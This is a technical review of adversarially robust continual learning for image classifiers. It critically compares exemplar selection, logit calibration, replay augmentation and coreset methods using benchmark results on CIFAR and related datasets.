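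In the last task of Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 exemplars, each old class has about 25 images and each new class has 5,000. Ignoring α, v is log(10,200/25) ≈ 6.01 for an old class and log(10,200/5,000) ≈ 0.71 for a new one. The difference is 5.30, or log 200, so calibration divides the odds of an old class against a new one by 200.

If an attacked truck leaves the network split evenly between "car" and "truck", calibration cuts the probability of "car", and with it the downward push on the car logit, from 0.50 to about 0.005. For a stored car to which the network assigns 90% car and 10% truck, calibration changes the probabilities to roughly 4% car and 96% truck, so training strongly raises the car logit and lowers the truck logit. The logits of old classes therefore build up a surplus during training, which remains at test time, when calibration no longer subtracts from them.

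The formula is close to the logit adjustment that researchers use for datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. That fits Kwon and Kim's diagnosis of imbalance, but a factor of 200 is much larger than the imbalance within batches. In ER's equal batches, each new class appears only four times as often as each old one. The stronger correction may help because memorised exemplars barely affect the weights.

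Mi and colleagues assign future classes the average v of the classes seen so far. If v were zero for future classes, their logits would look relatively high during training, and the loss would push those logits down before the first image of each class appeared.

The α term matters less than the class counts. Subtracting the same constant from every logit changes nothing, so α has an effect only where it differs between classes. In tests with TRADES and without RAER, calibration with α set to zero already raised clean accuracy from 22.42% to 38.85% and PGD-20 accuracy from 15.72% to 17.56%. The chosen value of 3.5 gave 18.58% under PGD-20, but the gain over zero is well within the variation between runs. At 7.0, robust accuracy fell to 13.89%, which Mi and colleagues attribute to the network no longer learning the current task properly.

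### Results with both methods

These are the class-incremental results on Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 exemplars, averaged over three runs:

| | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER with adversarial training | 28.18% | 17.86% | 16.94% |
| The same with RAER and calibration | 35.68% | 18.40% | 18.16% |
| ER with TRADES | 22.42% | 15.72% | 15.53% |
| The same with RAER and calibration | 43.34% | 19.85% | 18.35% |

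With standard adversarial training, the PGD-20 gain of 0.54 points is no larger than the spread between runs. The gain with TRADES is larger, at 4.13 points, but it starts from a lower baseline. The best combination is better than plain ER and standard adversarial training by 1.99 points under PGD-20 and 1.41 points under AutoAttack, about as much as a randomly filled buffer would gain from doubling in size.

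Clean accuracy improves far more, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the *Supplementary Materials* list two figures, 47.70% and 35.68%, for what appears to be the same combination with standard adversarial training. The corresponding robust accuracies are close, at 18.20% and 18.40%.

The gain is more convincing with 5,120 exemplars. With standard adversarial training, accuracy rose from 27.28% to 31.31% under PGD-20 and from 26.69% to 30.49% under AutoAttack, with very little variation between runs. Robust forgetting fell from 41.66 to 20.46 points. TRADES reached only 23.07%, with a standard deviation of 6.10 points.

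On Split-CIFAR-100, TRADES alone did not benefit from more exemplars, but it did with the two methods added. They raised its class-incremental accuracy under PGD-20 from 5.43% to 9.93% with 500 exemplars, and from 5.35% to 12.75% with 2,000. The gains were smaller under AutoAttack: 2.39 points instead of 4.50 with 500 exemplars, and 6.01 instead of 7.40 with 2,000. On Split-Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain with 200 exemplars was 0.18 points, from 2.04% to 2.22%, over two runs.

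A vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions, had by far the largest class-incremental gain. With 200 exemplars and adversarial training, its accuracy rose from 18.05% to 30.42% under PGD-20 and from 17.71% to 30.24% under AutoAttack. This is more than the ResNet-18 achieved with 5,120 random exemplars. The two networks had almost identical baselines, so it is unclear why the same methods added 12 points to the transformer and half a point to the ResNet-18. Mi and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they ran no ablation on the transformer to show whether selection or calibration was responsible.

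### The adaptive attacks

A defence should also be tested against attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. Mi and colleagues adapted their attacks by applying the training-time calibration to the logits during attack generation. In the class-incremental setting, this made the attacks weaker. With TRADES and 200 exemplars, accuracy rose from 19.85% under standard PGD-20 to 23.99% under the adapted version, and from 18.35% under standard AutoAttack to 41.76% under the adapted version.

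They suspect that the attack overfits to the calibration. There may be a simpler reason, at least for AutoAttack. Calibration favours new classes so heavily that the calibrated logits misclassify many clean images of old classes. AutoAttack does not alter images that are misclassified from the start. The network uses no calibration at test time, so it classifies many of these unaltered images correctly. This would explain why 41.76% is so close to the clean accuracy of 43.34%. Either way, an attack that does less damage than the standard one provides no extra evidence of robustness.

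In the task-incremental setting, one adapted attack exposed a weakness. With TRADES and 5,120 exemplars, the combined method scored 69.38% under standard AutoAttack, nearly five points above the 64.52% for ER with TRADES alone. That apparent improvement disappears under the adapted version, which lowered the combined method's score to 60.69%. With 200 exemplars, the adapted attack lowered the score by only about one point, to 58.32%, still well above the baseline's 51.50%.

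Tests with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, suggest that some of the class-incremental gain is real. With 200 exemplars, the share of attacks that failed rose from 7.55% to 17.49%. Obscured gradients cannot explain this increase, because RayS does not use gradients.

### How much comes from selection

The ablations all use ER with TRADES on Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 exemplars. The table gives accuracy under PGD-20, with standard deviations over three runs:

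| | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| ER with TRADES | 15.72% ± 0.82 | 51.33% ± 2.30 |
| RAER only | 15.50% ± 0.12 | 59.50% ± 1.82 |
| Calibration only | 18.58% ± 1.90 | 53.64% ± 1.48 |
| RAER and calibration | 19.81% ± 1.75 | 55.71% ± 3.47 |
| RAER and calibration, with the value for future classes | 19.85% ± 1.55 | 59.41% ± 0.61 |

Adding RAER to calibration gains 1.23 points in the class-incremental setting and 2.07 in the task-incremental one. Mi and colleagues take this as proof that the selected images describe the data better. But with three runs and standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.5 points, both differences are smaller than their standard errors and could easily be zero.

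Mi and colleagues also report that selection cut robust forgetting in the class-incremental setting from 21.77 to 9.61 points. Final accuracy rose by only 1.23 points, so the network must also have learned new tasks less well.

RAER alone does not improve robustness in class-incremental learning. Clean accuracy in that setting was only 18.21%. If the network assigns nearly every old image to a new class, storing better examples of the old classes cannot help much. Mi and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial training suppresses the old classes too strongly for selection to make a difference until calibration corrects the suppression.

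When the task label removes the competition between old and new classes, RAER alone adds 8.17 points, several times the standard error. It then does as well as the complete method, so calibration seems to add nothing here. Calibration without the value for future classes even appears to reduce the gain. Calibration thus seems to stop new classes from swamping old ones, while selection seems to preserve the distinctions within each old task.

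### Outliers and the threshold

The name of the method suggests that images are worth storing because they are hard to attack. Varying the threshold tests this idea, again under PGD-20 and without calibration:

| Threshold | Images excluded | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 11 | none | 15.72% ± 0.82 | 51.33% ± 2.30 |
| ρ = 10 | wrong at every step | 15.31% ± 0.18 | 59.88% ± 1.21 |
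| ρ = 5 | wrong at five or more steps | 15.50% ± 0.12 | 59.50% ± 1.82 |
| ρ = 1 | wrong at any step | 15.06% ± 0.17 | 56.92% ± 0.36 |

Setting ρ = 10, which excludes only images that the network gets wrong at all ten steps, is enough to get the whole task-incremental gain. The network probably misclassifies most of these images even without an attack, either because they are odd or mislabelled or because it hasn't learned them yet. Also excluding images that the network starts to get wrong halfway through the attack (ρ = 5) brings no further benefit. Storing only images that it never gets wrong during the attack (ρ = 1) lowers performance by two to three points, which Mi and colleagues attribute to a loss of diversity. The results therefore favour excluding the images that the network always gets wrong over storing only the safest ones, although three runs are too few to be sure of the difference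 between ρ = 5 and ρ = 1.

The thresholds may also select more similar sets of examples than their values suggest. Average robust forgetting for ER with TRADES was 64.95 points, so its robust accuracy on an old task must have peaked at about 65% or more. If k was computed around that time, it would have been zero for most training images, and those images would have qualified under any of the thresholds.

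By the same reasoning, the gain is surprisingly large. Clean forgetting was 77.25 points, so the network at its best misclassified at most 23% of an old task's clean test images, and presumably fewer of its training images. A random buffer of 200 would then contain perhaps 45 images at most that the network misclassified even without an attack. Replacing them raised task-incremental robust accuracy by eight points. Judging by the baseline's results with 200 and 5,120 exemplars, a random buffer would need about 1,500 images to gain that much.

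Either the few images the filter rejects do harm, or something besides the filter changed, possibly the timing of buffer updates. Reservoir sampling lets images from the current task replace old exemplars as soon as they arrive, whereas the RAER pseudocode adds a task's images to the buffer only when the task ends. The row for ρ = 11 repeats the result of ordinary ER, so it doesn't control for this difference. Running RAER's own procedure with the filter switched off would settle the question, as would examining the rejected images.

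### Selectors designed for clean accuracy

Mi and colleagues also tested two earlier selection rules under adversarial training. One is gradient-based sample selection (GSS), by Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*. Their starting point is that an update for new data should not raise the loss on any old example, which holds to a first approximation if its gradient does not point against the gradient of the new data. Each old example thus sets a constraint, and the buffer should keep the constraints that rule out the most harmful updates. In practice, this means choosing exemplars whose gradients $g_i$ point in directions as different as possible, as measured by cosine similarity:

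$$\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

A version that needs less computation compares each new example with a few random exemplars (ten in the experiments) and tends to replace exemplars that resemble others. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 exemplars and ordinary training, it reached 33.56% clean accuracy, compared with 28.6% for random storage. But the random rule was a weak baseline because it filled 849 of its 1,000 slots with images from the last task, which reservoir sampling would not do.

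The other rule is ASER, from Shim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value*. "Adversarial" here has nothing to do with attacks on images. A Shapley value is a data point's average contribution to a result over all the subsets it could join, and here the result is correct classification by nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. The value $s_j(i)$ of exemplar i for image j is positive if the two share a label and negative if they do not, and it tends to be larger in size the closer they are. The better of their two versions replays the exemplars with the highest score

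$$\text{ASV}_\mu(i) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} s_j(i) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k \in B} s_k(i)$$

where S is a class-balanced sample of the buffer and B is the current batch of b images. High scores go to exemplars that are typical of their own class but also lie close to new images of other classes. For storage, ASER uses only the first term and keeps typical exemplars.

With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, this version reached 14.0% with 1,000 exemplars and 21.7% with 5,000, compared with 11.2% and 20.1% for ER. GSS did worse than ER in the same tests, scoring 9.3% and 15.9%. GSS's advantage over random storage had therefore disappeared on a harder dataset, even without an attacker.

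Under adversarial training with 200 exemplars on Split-CIFAR-10, random storage had the highest class-incremental robust accuracy, at 17.86%. GSS reached 16.67% and ASER 14.06%. In the task-incremental setting, GSS tied with random storage at about 44%, while ASER scored 30.65% with a standard deviation of 14.44 points.

The ASER result is weak evidence about selection, because Mi and colleagues trained ASER for 20 passes per task and ER for 50. ASER's clean accuracy was also more than nine points lower, as expected of an undertrained network. The comparison with GSS is fairer, because GSS also had 50 passes, though at a lower learning rate, and its clean accuracy of 27.59% was within a point of random storage's 28.18%. The gap in robust accuracy was only 1.19 points, but that is larger than the spread between runs.

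A preference for unusual gradients could produce such a gap. A mislabelled truck's gradient points in a different direction from those of the correctly labelled trucks around it, so GSS would count it as diverse and tend to keep it. Aljundi and colleagues explicitly exclude outliers from their analysis. RAER with ρ at 10 would reject the same truck as long as the network predicted a class other than its label.

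## Altering stored examples by mixing and perturbation

A learner that can store only 200 images can also make better use of them by altering them before each replay. Three methods published between 2022 and 2024 do this, and all three produce images closer to a decision boundary than the stored ones. One is designed only to reduce forgetting, while the other two are also meant to improve robustness.

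### Perturbing exemplars towards the new classes

Retrospective adversarial replay (RAR), from 2022, uses an attack to fight forgetting. Kumari, Wang and colleagues, in *Retrospective Adversarial Replay for Continual Learning*, argue that the best images to replay are those that the network is about to confuse with a new class. A small random buffer contains few such images, so RAR makes them. At each training step, the learner does the following:

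1. It makes a trial update on the current batch alone. The resulting weights θ′ show where the network would go without replay.
2. It draws ten exemplars from the buffer.
3. It pairs each exemplar with the most similar image of a different class in the current batch. Similarity here means the distance between the two images' features, the outputs of a hidden layer under θ′.
4. It alters the exemplar, within a set limit, so that its features move towards those of its partner.
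5. It goes back to the original weights and trains on the current batch, the exemplars and the altered copies, which keep their correct labels.

Writing h for the features, step 4 looks for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{z}\ \|h_{\theta'}(z) - h_{\theta'}(x_{\text{new}})\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_{\text{old}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Suppose the exemplar is a car and its partner is a truck. The altered image still looks like a car to a person, but the trial network's features for it are close to those of a truck. Training on it with the label "car" corrects the confusion before it sets in. On Split-CIFAR-10, two gradient steps work about as well as five or ten, probably because each exemplar and its partner are already similar.

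An extended version adds MixUp, a common augmentation that blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. The learner blends pairs of exemplars, then perturbs the blends. If it blends a car with a bird and perturbs the result towards a truck, one image provides information about the boundaries between all three classes.

These are the clean accuracies on Split-CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting, after a single pass over the data and averaged over 15 runs:

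| | 200 exemplars | 500 exemplars | 1,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 25.7% | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| ER with MixUp | 24.9% | 33.0% | 37.5% |
| ER with RAR | 33.2% | 40.4% | 44.0% |
| ER with MixUp and RAR | 37.2% | 41.6% | 44.4% |

RAR with 200 exemplars does slightly better than ER with 500. With 200 exemplars, MixUp does not improve ER, but it adds four points to RAR. MixUp's benefit almost disappears at 1,000 exemplars, which is consistent with the idea that it makes up for a lack of variety. Average forgetting with 200 exemplars falls from 51.3 points with ER to 37.6 with RAR and 27.4 with RAR and MixUp together.

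Some of RAR's gain comes simply from altering the images. As a control, Kumari and colleagues added random noise to the exemplars, of the same size as RAR's perturbations. With 500 exemplars, noise alone raised ER's accuracy from 31.9% to 38.3%, three quarters of RAR's gain. Noise accounted for about a third of the gain with 200 exemplars, and almost none on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 exemplars.

Altering the exemplars also mattered more than choosing which ones to replay. Kumari and colleagues filled every buffer by reservoir sampling and compared three ways of drawing from it: at random, by ASER's score, and by maximally interfered retrieval (MIR), which picks the exemplars whose loss rises most after the trial update. With 200 exemplars, random choice reached 25.7%, ASER 24.2% and MIR 28.0%. Adding RAR raised these to 33.2%, 34.5% and 33.3%, leaving MIR only 0.1 points ahead of random choice.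 With 500 exemplars, RAR reduced MIR's lead over random choice from 5.6 points to 2.7.

None of these figures measures resistance to attack, because Kumari and colleagues tested only on unaltered images. When they call RAR robust, they mean that it is not sensitive to its settings. RAR trains on the new classes' images without altering them, so those classes get no adversarial training until their images are in the buffer. RAR may make old classes somewhat harder to attack, but these results don't justify citing it as a defence.

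### Mixing old and new boundary examples

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) aimed to make networks resistant to attack. They started from iCaRL, a replay method that uses distillation and fills the buffer by "herding", which keeps images close to the centre of their class. These images help the network retain the typical features of a class, but Bai and colleagues argue that they do little for robustness, which depends on images near the decision boundary. Their method, task-aware boundary augmentation (TABA), synthesises boundary images during training and leaves the buffer unchanged.

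Like RAER, TABA gets its information for free from the attacks made during training, but it puts that information to the opposite use. It collects the images that the network misclassified under attack in the previous epoch and sorts them into a pool of exemplars and a pool of current images. Each synthetic image blends one member of each pool:

$$\bar{x} = \lambda x_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{new}}, \qquad \bar{y} = \lambda y_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{new}}$$

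TABA keeps the mixing weight λ between 0.45 and 0.55, while ordinary MixUp lets it range from 0 to 1. If a colour value is 200 in a stored car image and 100 in a new truck image, then with λ = 0.48 the blend has a value of 148 and the label "48% car, 52% truck". The learner applies an adversarial attack to the blend and trains on the result along with the other images.

The blended label may matter as much as the blended image. With cross-entropy, training on this blend raises the car logit whenever the network gives "car" a probability below 0.48, whereas training on ordinary attacked truck images always lowers it. Every blend includes one old example, so TABA also partly offsets the imbalance between old and new data.

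Bai and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 2,000 exemplars, the usual limit of 8/255, and seven PGD steps for both training and testing. On Split-CIFAR-10 they found:

| | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with adversarial training | 60.36% | 36.83% | 16.71% |
| The same, with boundary images stored in the buffer | 66.52% | 36.91% | 10.88% |
| The same, with ordinary MixUp | 46.96% | 33.11% | 20.36% |
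| The same, with TABA | 65.97% | 38.41% | 19.74% |

TABA improved on plain replay by 5.61 points on clean images and 3.03 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, in five tasks of 20 classes, it gained 1.22 points under AutoAttack but lost 1.51 on clean images. The pattern was similar when the tasks had unequal numbers of classes.

The PGD column is misleading here. Plain replay's accuracy is 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a gap of about one point in Mi and colleagues' experiments. Storing boundary images appears harmless under PGD but lowers accuracy by 5.83 points under AutoAttack.

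The ablation casts doubt on the reasoning behind TABA. Bai and colleagues began with ordinary MixUp and added their three changes one at a time:

| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MixUp | 46.96% | 20.36% |
| Blending only boundary images | 54.84% | 15.45% |
| Also taking one old and one new image | 59.61% | 15.87% |
| Also keeping λ near one half | 65.97% | 19.74% |

The paper describes its ablation results as steady improvement, which is true of clean accuracy. But restricting MixUp to boundary images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost five points, and the full method recovered most, but not all, of that loss. If vulnerable images were especially valuable for robustness, the restriction should have helped. The ablation doesn't test MixUp with λ near one half and no restriction to boundary images.

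### A later test of TABA

Cho and colleagues re-implemented TABA as a baseline for their own method, FLAIR. Bai and colleagues had released no code and few training details, so the two versions may differ. Both rows of the table labelled "plain replay" refer to iCaRL with adversarial training, on Split-CIFAR-10 with 2,000 exemplars:

| | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: plain replay | 60.36% | 16.71% |
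| Bai and colleagues: TABA | 65.97% | 19.74% |
| Cho and colleagues: plain replay | 57.78% | 25.87% |
| Cho and colleagues: TABA, λ = 0.5 | 40.48% | 18.45% |
| Cho and colleagues: TABA, λ = 0 | 59.94% | 24.18% |

In this version, blending seriously hurt accuracy. The best value of λ was close to 0, and at 0 TABA's formula uses the new image alone, with no blending. Compared with that best value, λ = 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 19.46 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.73 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that the boundary augmentation has no significant benefit.

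The comparison between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0 is the most informative because only the blending differs. Plain replay and TABA also differ in distillation, with one using clean images and the other attacked images. A faulty re-implementation could still explain the result, but Cho and colleagues' plain replay was six points more robust than the TABA model Bai and colleagues reported. TABA's three-point gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence, since training the same baseline better gains nine points.

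The re-implemented TABA also scored lower than plain replay in other settings, even with the best λ. With 2,000 exemplars, it scored 7.16% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, against 8.20% for plain replay, and 12.03% against 17.13% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With 500 exemplars, it scored lower on all three datasets.

Ordinary augmentation worked better. FLAIR trains the old and new classes' outputs separately and distils the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. When Cho and colleagues added automatic augmentation, which applies varied standard transformations to all training images, FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 27.65% to 30.06% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.77% to 40.10% on SVHN. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.52 points. Even without a buffer, FLAIR with augmentation scored 20.46%, slightly more than the published TABA model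 achieved with 2,000 exemplars.

### Adding a small share of attacked copies

*Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2024) takes a simpler approach. It attacks exemplars with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is equivalent to one PGD step of size ε from the unaltered image. It picks ε at random between 1/255 and 16/255, so the strongest changes are twice the usual limit. The learner replays some of these altered copies alongside the originals. The copies that the network misclassifies show where classes overlap, and those it still classifies correctly add variety. The main purpose is to stop the network from memorising the buffer.

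Khan and colleagues tried replaying 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the altered copies. With a buffer of 1,024 exemplars, 10% means about 100 altered images. These are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, split into different numbers of tasks:

| | 9 tasks | 5 tasks | 2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 67.62% | 75.97% | 80.26% |
| ADRM, 10% | 74.76% | 80.59% | 83.95% |
| ADRM, 100% | 65.39% | 76.21% | 82.86% |
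| MEMO | 80.60% | 85.93% | 87.81% |

Replaying a small share of attacked copies helped, most of all in the longest task sequence. Replaying all of them brought little or no improvement over ER with five or nine tasks. MEMO shares its general layers across tasks and adds specialised layers for each new one. It had the highest accuracy on unaltered images in all three splits, so expanding the network helped more on those images than altering exemplars did.

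The ranking changed on corrupted images. Khan and colleagues tested eleven methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 19 types of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, at increasing severity. ADRM had the highest average accuracy on 15 of the 19, while MEMO did poorly. The test is fair because the corruptions do not depend on the model, so every method can be tested on the same images.

The evaluation of adversarial robustness falls short because attacks depend on the model they target. Khan and colleagues used perturbed CIFAR-10 images from their 2022 paper, apparently the same images for every method, and do not say which network the attacks had targeted. The test therefore measures how well each model resists attacks designed for another network. Attacks that use the model's own gradients, as in PGD-20 or AutoAttack, would normally reduce accuracy far more. The ranking of methods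 may also partly reflect how much each model resembles the targeted network.

ADRM's lead on these images is therefore evidence that it resists transferred perturbations, but little evidence of how it would handle a direct attack. It is unlikely to resist a direct attack well, since it trains on clean images from the current task and only a few exemplars altered in a single step, and ER had little robustness even after training with ten-step attacks on every image. Khan and colleagues' account of how the share of altered copies affects robustness is also hard to follow. They write that robustness increased with that share, but also that the 10% version did best of the five on the adversarial images.

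In *Release the Potential of Memory Buffer in Continual Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) transform the whole buffer with a neural network that includes some randomness. This makes the exemplars more diverse and harder to overfit without keeping a second copy of them.

### Vulnerable examples or safe ones

TABA and RAER seem to rest on opposite beliefs about easily attacked images. Bai and colleagues hold that images near the boundary are easier to attack and therefore contribute more to robustness. They equate remembering how to resist attacks with preserving the boundary learned through adversarial training. Mi and colleagues exclude the most vulnerable images because, according to the *Supplementary Materials*, such images "over-fit the boundary of the current task" and so represent their class poorly once other classes arrive.

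Much of the conflict disappears when choosing which images to store is separated from altering them for replay. TABA stores central images and RAR stores random ones, but both create boundary images later, using the current weights. Mi and colleagues also attack every exemplar before replaying it, so even their safest ship image is pushed towards another class before the network trains on it. Creating boundary images at replay makes sense because stored images are fixed while the boundary keeps moving. An image on the boundary in task 2 may be far from it by task 5, but an attack run in task 5 uses the boundary as it is then.

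Bai and colleagues' own results support this for storage. When they put boundary images into the buffer, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.71% to 10.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.99% to 6.51% on CIFAR-100. The drop may be partly specific to iCaRL, which relies on exemplars to approximate the centre of each class, but the researchers had good reason to hope for the opposite result.

There is still disagreement over which exemplars to alter. TABA picks vulnerable ones as parents for its blends, and RAER would have kept many of these out of the buffer. But RAER measures vulnerability during the image's own task, while TABA measures it again in every epoch. An image of a car that was safe in task 1 can easily be vulnerable by task 4, so a buffer filled by RAER could still supply TABA with parents.

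Excluding moderately vulnerable images also seems to make little difference. In Mi and colleagues' threshold tests, excluding only images that the network got wrong at every attack step worked as well as the stricter rule. Images that the network got wrong at every step are also the worst candidates for alteration. If a truck is stored with the label "ship", every copy made from it repeats the error, and altering it to look more like the other trucks makes the error worse.

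There is a stronger case for generating boundary images by perturbation than by blending. In the example above, the blended value of 148 lies 52 levels from the car and 48 from the truck, at least six times the attacker's limit of 8. Blending therefore trains the network on a region that the attacker cannot reach from either photograph, which may be why it did so badly in Cho and colleagues' test. RAR's perturbed images stay close to the original and keep its label, but their measured benefit is on clean images. An adversarially trained learner already replays perturbed exemplars, and it is not yet known whether perturbing them towards the new classes, as RAR does, would protect the old classes better than an ordinary attack. Finding out would require comparing the two under AutoAttack with the same buffer.

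## Choosing a coreset by optimisation

Each storage rule compared so far relies on a guess about what makes an image worth keeping, such as being hard to attack or having an unusual gradient. Bilevel coreset selection instead searches directly for the subset that trains the best model. *Robustness-Preserving Lifelong Learning via Dataset Condensation* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to use this idea for robustness, with a method called DERPLL ("Data-Efficient Robustness-Preserving Lifelong Learning").

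### The two-level problem

Suppose a task has N training examples and the buffer has room for n of them. Each example gets a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the buffer keeps the example and 0 if it does not. The best choice solves

$$\min_{w \in \{0,1\}^N,\ \sum_i w_i = n}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta^{*}(w); x_i, y_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

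The inner level, on the right, trains a model on the chosen examples alone. The outer level measures that model's loss on all N examples.

As a small example, suppose we choose two of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9 as the coreset. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on an example is the squared difference between θ and that example. Training on all five numbers gives θ = 3, with a mean squared error of 10, and any θ has an error of 10 + (θ − 3)² over the five. Training on a pair sets θ to the pair's mean, so the best pair is {2, 3}, whose mean of 2.5 is the closest to 3 and gives an error of 10.25. The average error over all ten possible pairs is 13.75.

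Now suppose an adversary may shift each number by up to 4. The worst shift is directly away from θ, so a distance of |x − θ| becomes |x − θ| + 4. Squaring and averaging gives

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{mean squared error} + 8 \times \text{mean absolute error} + 16$$

The mean squared error is lowest at the mean of the data, 3, but the mean absolute error is lowest at the median, 2. The extra term lowers the best θ, and {1, 3}, whose mean is 2, becomes the best pair. Training on a pair against this adversary still gives the pair's mean, so the change comes entirely from the outer level.

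A subset chosen for clean loss can thus be the wrong choice for worst-case loss. The difference in this example is small, as {1, 3} has a worst-case loss of 44.60 and {2, 3} has 44.65. It also takes a strong adversary to change the best pair, which remains {2, 3} if the adversary can shift the numbers by less than 3.75.

### Influence scores and the inverse Hessian

There are about 10⁴²⁴ ways to choose 200 images from a task of 10,000, so nobody can try them all. Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, build the subset greedily. They start with one random example, train on it, and add the example that would lower the outer loss fastest if its weight rose slightly above zero. They then adjust the weights of the chosen examples and repeat until the subset is full. The example they add is the one with the highest influence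 score:

$$\text{score}(k) = \nabla \ell_k(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla g(\theta)$$

Here g is the outer loss and H is the Hessian of the inner loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Giving example k a little more weight shifts the trained model's parameters in proportion to $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of g gives the change in the outer loss.

The score is accurate only for small changes in weight. If the greedy method starts with the number 2 in the example above, the score is proportional to x − 2, so the method adds 9. With adjustable weights, giving 2 six times the weight of 9 produces a mean of exactly 3. With equal weights, the mean is 5.5 and the error is 16.25, which is worse than the average for a random pair. In their continual-learning experiments, Borsos and colleagues used equal weights to keep the selection time comparable with that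 of other methods.

The inverse Hessian makes the method impractical for deep networks. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries and would take up nearly 500 terabytes. An iterative solver can approximate the score without storing the matrix, but Borsos and colleagues report that each adjustment of the weights then takes a minute on a graphics processor. The greedy method needs such adjustments after every example it adds.

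They therefore replace the network with its neural tangent kernel when selecting examples. The kernel describes how an infinitely wide version of the network would learn, and using it makes each adjustment 200 times faster. Because the amount of computation grows with the cube of the coreset's size, they recommend the method only for coresets of up to 500 examples.

With ordinary training on Split-CIFAR-10 and 200 exemplars, the greedy coreset reached 37.60% accuracy and random selection reached 36.20%, with standard deviations of 2.41 and 3.19 points. Storing the images hardest to classify gave 28.10%. When the images arrived as a continuous stream with balanced classes, the coreset did no better than reservoir sampling.

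### DERPLL's relaxation

Jia and colleagues avoid both the greedy search and the inverse Hessian. They let each weight take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the weights add up to n. The inner level still trains on only the n examples with the largest weights.

A small change in a weight usually leaves the selected subset unchanged, so the outer loss doesn't change either. Its true gradient is therefore zero and can't guide the search. A straight-through gradient avoids this problem by rounding the weights to 0 or 1 in the forward calculation and ignoring the rounding in the backward calculation.

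To get the gradient, the method approximates the trained model with a few steps of gradient descent and differentiates through those steps. With a single step of size α from θ to θ′, and with f as the average loss on all the data, this gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} \approx -\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta')^{\top}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The search raises an example's weight if a training step on that example would lower the loss on the full data. With more training steps, the formula includes second derivatives but does not require inverting a matrix. After each update, a projection brings the example weights back into the permitted range.

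Suppose n is 2 and three candidates have weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the subset is the first two. If an update changes the weights to 0.8, 0.55 and 0.65, the third candidate replaces the second. The greedy method cannot make this swap because it never removes an example it has added.

### How robustness enters

Jia and colleagues write the selection problem with the ordinary training loss, such as cross-entropy, and neither level includes an attack. In terms of the five numbers, they are looking for {2, 3} rather than {1, 3}. The robustness comes from the way they train the network afterwards, with the loss

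$$\ell_{\text{AT}}(\theta_t; D_t) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[d(\theta_t, \theta_{t-1}; x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d(\theta_t, \theta_{t-1}; x+\delta)\big]\Big)$$

The first part is adversarial training on the current task's data $D_t$. The rest is distillation on the coreset S, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the new model $\theta_t$ and the previous model $\theta_{t-1}$. One distillation term uses clean exemplars, and the other uses exemplars attacked to make the two models' predictions differ as much as possible. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.1. They also describe adversarial training on the exemplars, which the formula does not include.

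The attacked term compares the two models on the same attacked image, so if the old model misclassifies it, the new model learns to give the same wrong answer. *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by matching the new model's output on the attacked image to the old model's output on the clean one. The distillation used unlabelled outside images that resembled the exemplars. Replacing ordinary distillation with this version raised final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.81% to 21.67%.

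### The experiment

Jia and colleagues split CIFAR-10 at random into five two-class tasks and trained a ResNet-18 with a buffer of 100 images per class. They used ten-step attacks for training and PGD-20 for testing, with the usual limit of 8/255. Only the selection rule differed between the three methods. These are the averages over all five tasks after training on the last one:

| | Clean | PGD-20 |
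|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.66% | 60.73% |
| Influence scores | 77.91% | 61.54% |
| DERPLL | 80.16% | 63.71% |

DERPLL's selection achieves robust accuracy 2.98 points higher than random selection and 2.17 points higher than selection by influence scores. It is unclear how well the influence scores represent the greedy method, because Jia and colleagues call them impractical for a ResNet-18 and do not explain how they computed them.

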